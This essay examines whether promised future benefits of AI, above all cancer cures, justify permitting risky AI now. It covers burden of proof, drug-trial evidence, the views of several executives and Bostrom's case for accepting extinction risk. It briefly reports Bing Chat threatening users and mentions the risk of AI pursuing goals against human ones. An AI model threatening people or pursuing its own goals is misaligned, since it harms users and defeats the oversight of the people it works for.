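# Promised future benefits as a reason to permit risky AI today

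## The argument from future benefits and who has to prove it

Companies, investors, public officials and some philosophers argue that society should accept the harms and risks of deploying artificial intelligence (AI) now because it will later bring benefits such as cures, longer lives, safer roads or lower emissions. A *promissory benefit claim* is a claim that a technology will bring a benefit in the future and that this is a reason to permit it today. Such reasoning is older than AI. For example, medicines regulators have let drugs onto the market because they showed early promise, and demanded proof afterwards.

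The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in his October 2023 essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reprinted a passage in which he says AI can save lives "if we let it". Fortune (2023) quoted his claims that any "deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder".

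Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The benefit would be large.
2. The benefit is likely to arrive.
3. This deployment, meaning the particular product or model up for permission, contributes to it.
4. Restricting the deployment would lose the benefit or delay it.
5. The benefit justifies the harm to the people who bear that harm.

### Why each premise needs its own evidence

Evidence for any one of these is not evidence for the other four. For example, cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, as Tristan Harris points out in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, and ending it would clearly be an immense good. But the size of that benefit doesn't show how likely it is.

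Good evidence that AI will speed up drug discovery would be evidence about the systems that chemists use. A company seeking permission for a companion chatbot could not rely on it without showing how the chatbot would help, perhaps through revenue or shared research. The *contribution* of a deployment is the part of a benefit that the world would lose, or get later, without that deployment. It can be close to zero even when the benefit is real and AI brings it about.

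Whether restricting AI would delay its future benefits depends on what a proposed rule would stop. In a reply to Andreessen, a second Fortune (2023) article questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. In a sense, an open letter had done so seven months earlier, when it called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. The pause would have applied to general-purpose models, which medical researchers also use. Most proposed rules are far narrower. For example, the European Union was then working on a ban on certain police uses of AI, which seems unlikely to have delayed any medicine.

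People who make the argument also often treat a delay in the benefits as a permanent loss. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, at least gives a mechanism. It argues that AI progress currently depends on a surge of investment and that investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter" from which the field would struggle to restart. That is a reason to expect a pause to last longer than intended, but the claim of a permanent loss needs a further argument, since the long-run fall in the cost of computing would continue.

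A rough sum shows how much the middle premises matter. The numbers here are invented. Say an AI programme would save 100,000 lives a year once it worked, and has a 20% chance of working. The deployment in question accounts for a tenth of the benefit, and a proposed safety test would hold it up by six months. The expected value of something is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. The expected cost of the test is therefore

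100,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1,000 lives.

A thousand lives is a serious matter and may well outweigh the harm the test would prevent, but it is one hundredth of the headline figure. Anyone who disputes the tenth or the six months needs evidence about that deployment and that test, rather than statistics on the disease.

The sum leaves out the fifth premise. Fortune's reply to Andreessen also mentioned the lives that AI "could just as theoretically end", and the people who died might not be those whom AI would otherwise have saved.

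### From hope to demonstrated outcome

Claims about promised benefits vary greatly in how much support they have, and can be ranked on five levels. The table uses the hypothetical example of an AI system that warns hospital staff when a patient is developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

| Rung | What someone claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | AI could transform hospital care. | Nothing that anyone could observe. |
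| Forecast | By 2030 this system will cut sepsis deaths by a tenth in the hospitals that use it. | 2030 comes and deaths have fallen by less. |
| Modelled estimate | If staff act on 80% of warnings, the system will save 500 lives a year. | Staff act on far fewer, or the same model gives wrong answers for past years. |
| Early result | In one hospital, treatment started an hour sooner. | Other hospitals see no such change, or treatment starts sooner and just as many patients die. |
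| Demonstrated outcome | Across many hospitals, fewer patients died than in similar hospitals without the system. | A larger or fairer comparison finds no difference. |

A claim with no date, measure or named product cannot be proven wrong, so it is safe to repeat but worthless as evidence. Jenna Burrell, research director of the institute Data & Society, made this point about talk of AI's future in general, saying that nobody can disprove what has not yet happened. Definite predictions can be checked. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, Burrell (2023) compared the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that diagnostic AI would make radiologists obsolete with the shortage of radiologists at the time she wrote. She could do that because Hinton had named a profession and an outcome.

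The middle rungs are more likely to mislead than the bottom one. A modelled estimate tends to look firmer than a forecast because it contains more numbers, but some of them, such as the 80%, may be guesses. An early result is real evidence, but often of something other than the outcome that matters. The earlier start to treatment in the table is a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measurement that people use in place of that outcome, which here is survival. Cancer trials use tumour shrinkage in the same way.

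The sociology of technological expectations studies how promises, before anyone can know whether they will come true, attract money, set research agendas and shape what regulators think is urgent. Burrell draws on a 2010 book by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who described technologists' attachment to a "proximate future" that is always just around the corner. They argued that this focus distracts from the present and excuses technologists from responsibility for it. The investment surge in wolajacy's essay shows a different effect, in which confidence in AI brings in money that pays for some of the progress people were confident about. Investors' enthusiasm is then partly a cause of progress, so it is not independent evidence that the benefits were coming anyway.

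### Who receives the benefit

Medical research has long dealt with the fifth premise, because researchers routinely expose some people to risk to learn things that will help others. In *Defining and Describing Benefit Appropriately in Clinical Trials* (2000), the bioethicist Nancy King examined when it is reasonable to claim a benefit. She observed that ethics committees spent hours on how to word the risks and very little time on whether the promised benefits were fair to claim.

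The classification from this work separates *direct benefit*, which a research subject gets from the treatment under study, from *aspirational benefit*, which a primer from NIEHS, the US institute for environmental health research, describes as benefit "to society, to science, to future patients". Incidental advantages of taking part, such as free tests and closer monitoring, fall between the two. In AI, a direct benefit goes to the people who bear the risk and comes from the product that exposes them to it. If a chatbot harms some of its lonely users and comforts others, the comfort may count as a direct benefit. A cancer drug that the same company's models may one day help to find is an aspirational benefit.

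This difference matters in research law. Bioethics slides from the NIH, the main US medical research agency, summarise US rules and several international codes. Under these, research that puts certain groups at more than minimal risk must offer them a prospect of direct benefit. For most adults, the review committee may also weigh the research's value to society. But unlike those adults, a pedestrian near a self-driving car or a welfare claimant whose file goes through an algorithm has not read and signed a consent form.

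Consent forms are not always honest about benefit either. In *Consent Forms and the Therapeutic Misconception*, King, Henderson and colleagues (2005) examined how 321 forms from gene transfer studies described the nature, size, duration and likelihood of any benefit to subjects. Nearly all the studies were early-phase trials in which a subject had little chance of getting better. Almost two thirds of the forms offered only surrogate endpoints, such as a shrinking tumour. In 83% the likelihood of benefit was indeterminate, with phrases like "you may or may not benefit". King and colleagues called a statement "contentless" when it named no particular benefit. In 56 forms the "Benefits" section contained only such statements, while other parts of the same form suggested a specific benefit. One form included the hope "that we can improve your symptoms and prolong your life". Only six of the 321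 forms consistently told subjects that the experimental treatment would not help them.

Ethics committees had to review these documents, and the field was under unusually close scrutiny. A company's launch announcement gets no comparable review, so there is little reason to expect it to describe the size, duration or likelihood of benefits any better.

Aspirational benefit can also become less plausible over time. King remarks in a note to her 2000 article that if later phases of research keep failing to show direct benefit, the whole line of research becomes less promising. Poor results in present patients should lower hopes for future ones.

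### Burden and standard of proof

Often somebody must decide even though the evidence doesn't settle whether a benefit is coming or a harm is real. The *burden of proof* determines which side loses in that case. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. People argue mostly about the burden, but the standard can matter just as much. A developer who must show that a product is "probably safe enough" may have an easier task than a regulator who must show beyond doubt that it is dangerous.

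Two opposed defaults dominate the debate over new technology. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, is the best-known advocate of *permissionless innovation*. His *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017) defines this as the view that the law should generally permit experiments with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and that society can deal with problems as they come up. This puts the burden of proof on objectors and holds them to a high standard. The *precautionary principle*, in the form that Thierer opposes, requires developers to prove that an innovation will cause no harm before they proceed. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) describes the choice for AI as one between a default closer to a green light and one closer to a red light, with many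 mixtures in between.

The best argument for permitting risky AI today is that people learn how to make things safe by using them. Early planes, trains and cars were "pretty damn risky", Thierer says in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, and a strict precautionary rule would have banned all three before trial and error could improve them. Refusing permission also has victims whom nobody sees. Critics of drug regulators have long complained that patients who die waiting for an approval never make the news, and accelerationists now apply the same idea to AI, calling it the "invisible graveyard". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, adds that the urge to legislate more often than not "outruns its justification".

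Trial and error works when an error is small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from. A plane crash kills the people on board, but investigators can study the wreckage. It is much less clear how people would learn from a harm that spreads slowly through millions of conversations, or from one so severe that no further trials are possible.

The case for precaution is strongest here. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, a LessWrong post, argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with the stakes of regulating it too little, because a society that stops can start again. If the technology is so good, she writes, people are unlikely to forget about it. Wolajacy disputes that a restart would be possible. If it is, Grace is right about the asymmetry, though a restart would not help those who die in the meantime.

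The precautionary principle is milder in legal texts than its reputation suggests. The best-known version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This lowers the standard of proof for acting, but it does not require anyone to prove that a product is harmless.

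Another argument for shifting the burden of proof depends on which side has the relevant information. In 1974 the International Court of Justice closed a case that New Zealand had brought over French nuclear tests in the atmosphere, because France had committed to stopping them. When France began a new series of underground tests in the Pacific in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to look at the case again. According to the United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation*, the court refused by 12 votes to 3, reasoning that only a return to atmospheric testing would affect the basis of the 1974 judgment.

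Judge Christopher Weeramantry, one of the three, observed in his 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice that in such disputes the necessary information may lie largely "in the hands of the party causing or threatening the damage". By New Zealand's account, France had allowed three limited investigations of one atoll and none of the other, where the larger explosions had taken place. The party with the information can also end the argument. Weeramantry noted that if the tests were as safe as France maintained, an environmental impact assessment confirming this would have defeated New Zealand's claim.

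He thought international law already allowed the court to put the burden of proof on France, but he left it on New Zealand. He asked only for a prima facie case (one strong enough to call for an answer) and held that New Zealand had made it. This low standard gave New Zealand most of the advantage it would have gained from shifting the burden.

Weeramantry's minority opinion concerned radioactive contamination and does not bind software developers, but its reasoning also applies to AI developers, because they hold the test results, incident reports and usage data. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recounts that when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in 2023, the company patched the problem and never published a report on what had gone wrong. The reasoning also extends to claims about benefits, which Weeramantry did not need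 it to cover. A developer who says that a product makes people healthier usually has the best data on that too, and so is the natural party to ask for it.

### Predicted benefits, forecast harms

Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, writes in *Predicted benefits, proven harms* (2023) that "the social benefits are still speculative, but the harms have been empirically demonstrated". He cites the low-paid workers who label data, the carbon emissions from training, and the use of AI to decide which patients get priority or predict which prisoners might reoffend. In his view, authors should therefore stop mentioning AI's potential for good just to seem balanced.

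A documented harm ranks above a hoped-for benefit on the ladder, and McQuillan is right that polite balance can hide this. But the harms he cites are on different rungs. The conditions of data labellers are on record, while the loss of a job "under threat of being replaced" is a forecast. He was also writing in June 2023, so whether a benefit is still speculative needs to be checked again for each product.

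The gravest alleged harms of AI are entirely forecasts. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue on precautionary grounds that international law obliges states to act against the danger of human extinction from AI. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely extinction is. Part of their evidence is a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who replied thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This is informed opinion, and it is evidence of the same strength as informed opinion that AI will cure diseases. Burrell said that both the extinction warnings and the rosy predictions create urgency and cannot be falsified.

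Weeramantry's argument is of limited use here because no party has the missing information. Requiring developers to disprove a catastrophe of unknown probability would amount to a ban, while requiring regulators to prove it in advance would amount to a permit. In such cases, the choice of who bears the burden of proof decides the outcome by itself, so it is better to argue openly about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

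Advocates of light regulation have their own double standard. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, wants policy to wait until researchers understand the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. In a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, he complains that the discussion still rests on "research questions and hypotheticals". But the deaths in Andreessen's manifesto are also hypothetical. Thierer likewise asks for evidence of concrete harm before anyone restricts a technology, yet he supports his claims about benefits with a generalisation, that innovation is the most important determinant of long-term human well-being. Even if that is true of innovation as a whole, it may not be true of the particular product being considered.

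The fair rule is to hold claims of benefit and harm to the same standard of evidence. If a forecast of benefit counts as a reason to permit risky AI, an equally well-supported forecast of harm counts as a reason to restrict it, and anyone who insists on demonstrated harm should also insist on demonstrated benefit. But this rule works as intended only if someone has looked for evidence of both. Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence tends to understate harm, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and unprecedented harms leave no evidence until they occur. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

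US state governments have mostly focused on AI's benefits. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. It scored each report from zero to two on how fully it discussed AI's benefits in each of nine areas of life, and did the same for risks. Benefits scored higher in all nine areas. Government services scored 30 out of 36 for benefits and 21 for risks, health scored 23 and 17, and no committee mentioned a risk in agriculture. Part of the gap may come from the method, since the committees tended to discuss risks such as bias in general terms and not area by area. The scores also don't show whether a benefit is real, since they only measure how fully a committee discussed it.

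Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees' reports treated capabilities and benefits as interchangeable. For example, they equated a system's ability to detect disease early with better health. The committees were less receptive to forecasts of harm than to forecasts of good. No report discussed the risk of AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, which appears in 48% of the research documents the team used for comparison. The committees hardly considered slowing or refusing adoption. The team suggests a precautionary approach instead, in which promoters would be asked for evidence of benefit. New Jersey's committee, where 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry, did consider the view that the state should wait until generative AI is better understood, but answered that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay".

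## The promise that AI will cure cancer

A cure for cancer is probably the best-known promised benefit of AI, and the promise was already common by early 2024. *"AI will cure cancer" misunderstands both AI and medicine* (Thomas, 2024) describes a late-night talk show on which sceptics and enthusiasts argued about AI safety and agreed only that AI would cure cancer.

### What the executives promised

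Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the most detailed forecast in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". His central claim was that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten (quoted in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, a 2026 essay by the physician Emilia Javorsky). He also thought AI might cut cancer deaths by 95%, according to *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, a 2026 Atlantic essay by Emma Pierson, a Berkeley AI professor whom Amodei once mentored.

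The forecast's five to ten years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, meaning systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work together in millions of copies. Amodei allowed for the time that animal experiments and clinical trials take. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) explained that the earlier essay had described a civilisation in which "the risks had been addressed", so the forecast also assumes that AI has already been made safe.

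Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told 60 Minutes in April 2025 that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that if AI stayed on its expected path, "maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer". Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The AI newsletter Transformer, which quoted Altman's post in August 2026, put the power available to AI data centres worldwide at about 30 gigawatts. Nobody has devoted a third of that power to cancer, so the figure doesn't refute Altman's claim. But the claim is hedged and has no date, so it is hard to see what evidence would refute it.

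People who promise that AI will cure cancer mean different things by a cure. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, explains that Hassabis means specialised tools that speed up drug discovery, while Amodei relies on AI that builds better AI until it can solve almost anything. Greg Brockman of OpenAI promoted the story of a man who used ChatGPT to help arrange a personalised vaccine for his dog's cancer. Epidemiologists use a stricter definition and consider a group of patients cured if, after five years, their survival looks the same as everyone else's. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, made the more modest promise that AI could help turn most cancers into "manageable conditions".

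The promise that AI will cure cancer becomes an argument against restricting AI when someone adds that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, as Andreessen did in his manifesto. Javorsky complains that, by this reasoning, any rule that might slow the race becomes "unconscionable". None of the three executives' statements is in itself such an argument. Altman was arguing for more data centres, and Amodei has used his forecast to ask for looser regulation of medicines, while asking for binding safety tests on the most powerful AI models.

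### What AI has done for medicine so far

The strongest evidence for the promise is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a long string of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines what can attach to it. Shape matters for medicine because most drugs work by attaching to a particular protein. Finding one shape in the laboratory could take a doctoral student years. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for nearly every protein in the human body, and the work won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024.

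Protein structure was an unusually good problem for AI. For decades, scientists around the world had deposited the structures they determined in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, so DeepMind could train its system on a large, clean set of examples that matched each sequence with its shape. The system had to produce only one kind of answer, and laboratories already had ways to check it. As Transformer points out, there is no "Cancer Data Bank". Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and treatments range from small molecules to living cells.

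Knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards developing a medicine. Five years after AlphaFold's release, Pierson writes that it "has not yet yielded revolutions in drug development".

Drugs that AI helped discover have reached human trials, which usually have three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on enough patients to support approval. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90% of such drugs had succeeded in phase 1, which is better than the industry average. About 40% had succeeded in phase 2, which is typical for the industry, though that figure was based on only ten drugs. *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (Axios, 2026) also reported that AI-discovered drugs fail in phase 2 about as often as others. AI may therefore be helping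 chemists make safer molecules without yet helping them pick ones that work.

One of the best-documented examples is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, which randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Among patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, the amount of air they could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while in the placebo group it fell by 20.

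This is an encouraging early result on the ladder in the previous section. But each group had only 17 or 18 patients, 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years, and lung capacity is a surrogate for survival. Rentosertib is also not a cancer drug. Transformer reported that, as of August 2026, no drug labeled "AI-discovered" had reached the market.

"AI-discovered" is an imprecise label, because nearly all large biomedical projects now use some machine learning. When a cancer vaccine from Moderna made news in August 2026, many people in Silicon Valley credited AI with discovering it. Moderna had used machine learning, but the vaccine was in human trials before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The vaccine is evidence that the kind of AI medical researchers have used for years is useful, but it is little evidence of what chatbots or their successors will do.

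The evidence is better for cancer screening. Demsas cites MASAI, a large Swedish trial in which radiologists read mammograms with or without the help of AI. The group screened with AI had 12% fewer interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. The difference could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that screening with AI was no worse. Even so, the trial tested a particular product on real patients, unlike the general promise that AI will cure cancer, which has not been tested.

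### Why intelligence may not be the bottleneck

Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argues that cancer research is short of things other than intelligence. Transformer made a similar argument in August 2026. If they are right, even a superintelligent AI, one far better than humans at almost everything, would spend much of its time waiting.

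An AI trying to cure cancer would be held up mainly by a lack of data. Nobody has equations for the human body like those that describe the atmosphere, so an AI has to learn biology from measurements, and many of the most useful ones don't exist. For example, a doctor can biopsy a tumour to learn why it has stopped responding to a drug, but measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so nobody can watch that cell evolve. Animals are an imperfect substitute. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that more than 90% of treatments that work in mice fail in people.

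Cancer trials take time because researchers must wait to see whether tumours recur, which may mean following patients for five or six years. In COVID vaccine trials, infected volunteers developed symptoms within days, so researchers learned quickly whether the vaccines worked. More computing power does not make tumours recur sooner or provide more patients to enrol.

The last obstacle is money, and new antibiotics are the clearest case. Doctors hold them in reserve to stop bacteria from becoming resistant, so a company can find a good one, possibly with AI, and still abandon it because too few people would buy it. Javorsky also gives the example of tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was hard to make and whose patent was close to expiring, so further trials were difficult to justify financially.

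Some of Javorsky's evidence is weaker than her argument. She says that the time medical knowledge takes to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, while drug approvals stayed flat, and infers that more intelligence would not help. But that doubling mostly means researchers are publishing more, not that they understand more. Drug approvals have also risen, with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approving 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024.

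In *F Cancer* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, agrees with most of her essay but thinks she underrates algorithms. He argues that beating cancer will also take AI that reasons much better about chemistry and biology. He quotes David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who said that current models are "not particularly good" at such questions because they learned from human language. On this view, intelligence is one of several bottlenecks, which seems more plausible than the claim that it isn't a bottleneck at all.

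### What AI's success in mathematics shows

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that trials are slow but this doesn't matter very much. In the comments on *The costs of caution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that human trials would hold up even hundreds of millions of AI researchers. Another answered that medicine could still jump forward by a century despite such delays.

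AI could increase the number of new medicines without shortening trials, because trials can run side by side. About 10% of the drugs that enter human trials eventually succeed. If AI raised this to 50%, a thousand candidates would yield 500 medicines instead of 100 in the same time, though each patient would still wait years for any given drug. The phase 2 results so far show no such improvement, but they come mostly from older and weaker AI systems.

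AI could also work on the bottlenecks directly. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) describes Formation Bio, a company that uses AI to speed up trials. A reader at Asimov Press, a biotechnology magazine, suggested that an AI as clever as the best researchers might invent new ways to get data, such as very accurate simulations or organs grown in a lab from a patient's own cells. If one of these methods matched results in people almost perfectly, researchers could test ideas a hundred times faster than in trials.

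Researchers would first have to show that its predictions matched what happened to real patients, which would require more trials at the ordinary speed. But they would not have to repeat all of this for every drug, so it could be a long initial delay rather than a permanent limit.

AI's record in mathematics also supports the promise. Interviewing Javorsky for the Center for Humane Technology in 2026, Tristan Harris pointed out that AI had recently solved previously unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed decades earlier. It had also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. These results make it hard to dismiss the medical promise on the grounds that AI only rearranges what people already know.

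Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and quickly find out whether it is right. An AI working in such a field can try an idea and, if it fails, try another, using very few resources and without hurting anyone. The AI also has an exact statement to prove. Pierson makes the same point about chess and coding. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who expects AI to transform much else, told Demsas that she doubts it will cure cancer because so many of the tasks involved are hard to verify.

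AI's successes in mathematics are good evidence about the parts of medicine that consist of thinking, such as choosing which protein to target, designing a molecule, planning an experiment and finding patterns in old data. They are weak evidence about how soon anyone will know whether the molecule helps. Medicine's equivalent of checking a proof in Lean is a clinical trial, which takes years and can harm people. Javorsky agreed with Harris that AI could greatly accelerate mathematics and physics, and successes there don't refute her argument about biology.

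### Amodei's request and Teslo's objection

In a post on X on 15 August 2026, Amodei wrote that saying AI will cure cancer was "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people found it deceptive. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He said that "actually curing cancer" would work. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reported that he also spoke of "early glimmers" of results in biology and said he would avoid empty promises in the meantime.

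Two months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei had argued that regulators test new drugs so heavily because they assume most will fail, and that AI will make this assumption out of date. A drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process. He wrote that if his predictions were right, many treatments would soon "work really well out of the blue", and regulators should not meet them with "excessive skepticism".

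He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slower tests. AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, so that companies would not have to test it on several animal species. It might choose the dose, or supply a synthetic control arm, a comparison group that researchers build from existing data so that fewer patients have to go without the new drug. He also wants AI to help develop surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and brain diseases. He says he does not want "snake-oil drugs", and regulators would adopt the new methods only once they worked.

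Setting standards in advance seems sensible. The remark about scepticism is harder to defend, because regulators would have to change their attitude on the strength of a forecast. Where Amodei is right, ordinary scepticism should also cause less delay than usual. Researchers need fewer patients to prove a very large effect, as he says, and they can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. Scepticism causes the most delay for drugs whose benefit is small or slow to appear, and regulators have the most reason to be careful with those drugs.

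In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, explains why better drugs might not shorten trials. She was responding to an interview in which Amodei guessed that trials might take one year as AI got better at designing drugs. She thought he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if a drug is certain to work, researchers must still recruit patients, treat them and wait for the outcome.

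Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat whose ovaries they have removed, and about 84% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development, fewer than one would expect if the quality of candidates were the main obstacle. A phase 3 trial has to wait for enough people to break bones, which takes 10,000 to 16,000 participants, three to five years and between $500 million and $1 billion. That cost also weakens the argument that trials can run side by side, since somebody has to pay for all of them.

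Teslo's objection is weaker for cancer than for most chronic diseases. She lists oncology among the fields where trials can finish relatively quickly, partly because regulators often accept surrogate endpoints there. This also attracts investors. She cites research from 2015 which found that about 92% of approvals for blood cancers rested on surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted more than twice as much private research money. If AI speeds up medicine, cancer patients may therefore notice sooner than people with osteoporosis or Alzheimer's disease.

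Teslo and Amodei both want better surrogates, meaning quick measurements that predict survival, but AI can't supply them by itself. To show that a measurement predicts survival, researchers need data from trials that recorded both. Teslo reports that bone density took 12 years to officially qualify as an endpoint in osteoporosis trials, largely because companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay for the work. She wants to speed up small early trials so that AI has more human data to learn from. Australia, for example, lets most of these trials start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified.

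Pressure to accept weaker evidence is likely to grow. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, predicts that companies will push for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes for no traditional trial of whether a drug works. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called in August 2026 for "streamlining" the way the FDA tests and approves treatments. Here the promise about AI has become a reason to relax the rules that would show whether the promised treatments work.

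### Which AI systems a cure depends on

Even if AI cures cancer, limiting an AI product delays the cure only if that product contributes to it. Most of the medical successes so far came from specialised systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and systems that predict toxicity or read mammograms. They learned from curated scientific data and often came from universities and small companies. A law that restricted companion chatbots for children, or made companies liable for bad advice from a general chatbot, would not affect any of them.

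General-purpose models do help researchers, though. Pierson's doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data. Now they describe what they want in plain English, and AI carries out the analysis. One student recently made a medical discovery with its help. A broad limit on these models would therefore somewhat hinder medical research.

When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, it feared that people might use it to develop biological weapons, so it temporarily stopped the model from answering most basic questions about biology. According to The Atlantic, this made Fable 5 far less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. The block hindered cancer research because it was so broad. A company could instead exempt vetted cancer researchers and keep the block for everyone else.

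Limits on building the largest models are a harder case. If Hassabis's specialised tools are the most likely route to a cure, such limits would delay it little. If Amodei is right that a cure will come from AI far more capable than today's, a one-year pause might delay it by about a year. Cutting cancer deaths by 95% would save about 9.5 million lives a year. Pointing out that AI companies exaggerate doesn't settle the matter, because even a 5% chance that his forecast is right and that the pause causes a full year's delay would mean an expected loss of 475,000 lives.

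But Amodei, who made the most ambitious medical forecast, evidently thinks that some delay in developing AI can be worthwhile. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (September 2026) reported his view that if companies spent an extra year or two making AI safer before models reached critical levels of capability, it could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

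The race to build larger models may also slow cancer research by competing with it for money. Javorsky compares the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend pursuing superintelligence in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's budget of $7.2 billion. Biotechnology companies, meanwhile, are struggling to raise funds. But investors in data centres hope to profit from AI in every industry, and would not necessarily put their money into cancer research if they withdrew it. The National Cancer Institute's budget depends on Congress, not on these investors. To show that AI is depriving cancer patients of treatments, Javorsky would need evidence that investors had moved money from cancer research to AI.

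### Pierson's case for waiting

Pierson hopes that more powerful AI will be delayed, although she has more at stake in a cure for cancer than most people who write about the subject. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of several cancers. Her mother, who also has it, developed breast cancer at 45. Carriers have about a one in four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Shortly before she wrote her essay in June 2026, when she was 35, she had her ovaries removed, which brought on menopause and ended her ability to have children naturally.

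One of her reasons is that she does not expect AI to cure cancer soon, "certainly not enough to bet my life on it". Most of the AI experts in a survey she advised also expect slower progress than the heads of the AI companies do. She adds that medicine does not yet take full advantage of existing AI. She would welcome more powerful systems if a cure were their only result, but they will change much else, and she thinks institutions are unprepared. After Fable 5 was released, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic responded by shutting it down altogether.

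In a passage that Transformer quotes, Pierson writes that she will "wait a little longer for a cure" if that allows a more careful approach to AI, even if it means losing her fertility and living with her cancer risk. This is a serious answer to anyone who says that only healthy people can be patient. But Pierson can choose only for herself. She could lower her risk with surgery, whereas someone who is already dying of cancer may have no such option and could reasonably want to gamble on a less careful approach. Pierson doubts that a cure is close, however, and if she is right, the dying patient would gain little from that gamble.

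## Bostrom's case for accepting a risk of catastrophe in exchange for longer lives

Someone who is dying may reasonably try a dangerous treatment, because they will die without it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to everyone alive. He argues that even a high risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI could be worth taking for much longer lives. This is the most rigorous version of the argument from future benefits, because Bostrom states his assumptions as numbers, which lets readers change them and see how the conclusion changes. The paper surprised many readers, since his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject.

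Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette as other writers have. The operation could kill the patient today, but without it the patient has perhaps months to live, and success would bring many healthy years. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes drastically. Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so in his view choosing never to build one also means accepting a great many deaths.

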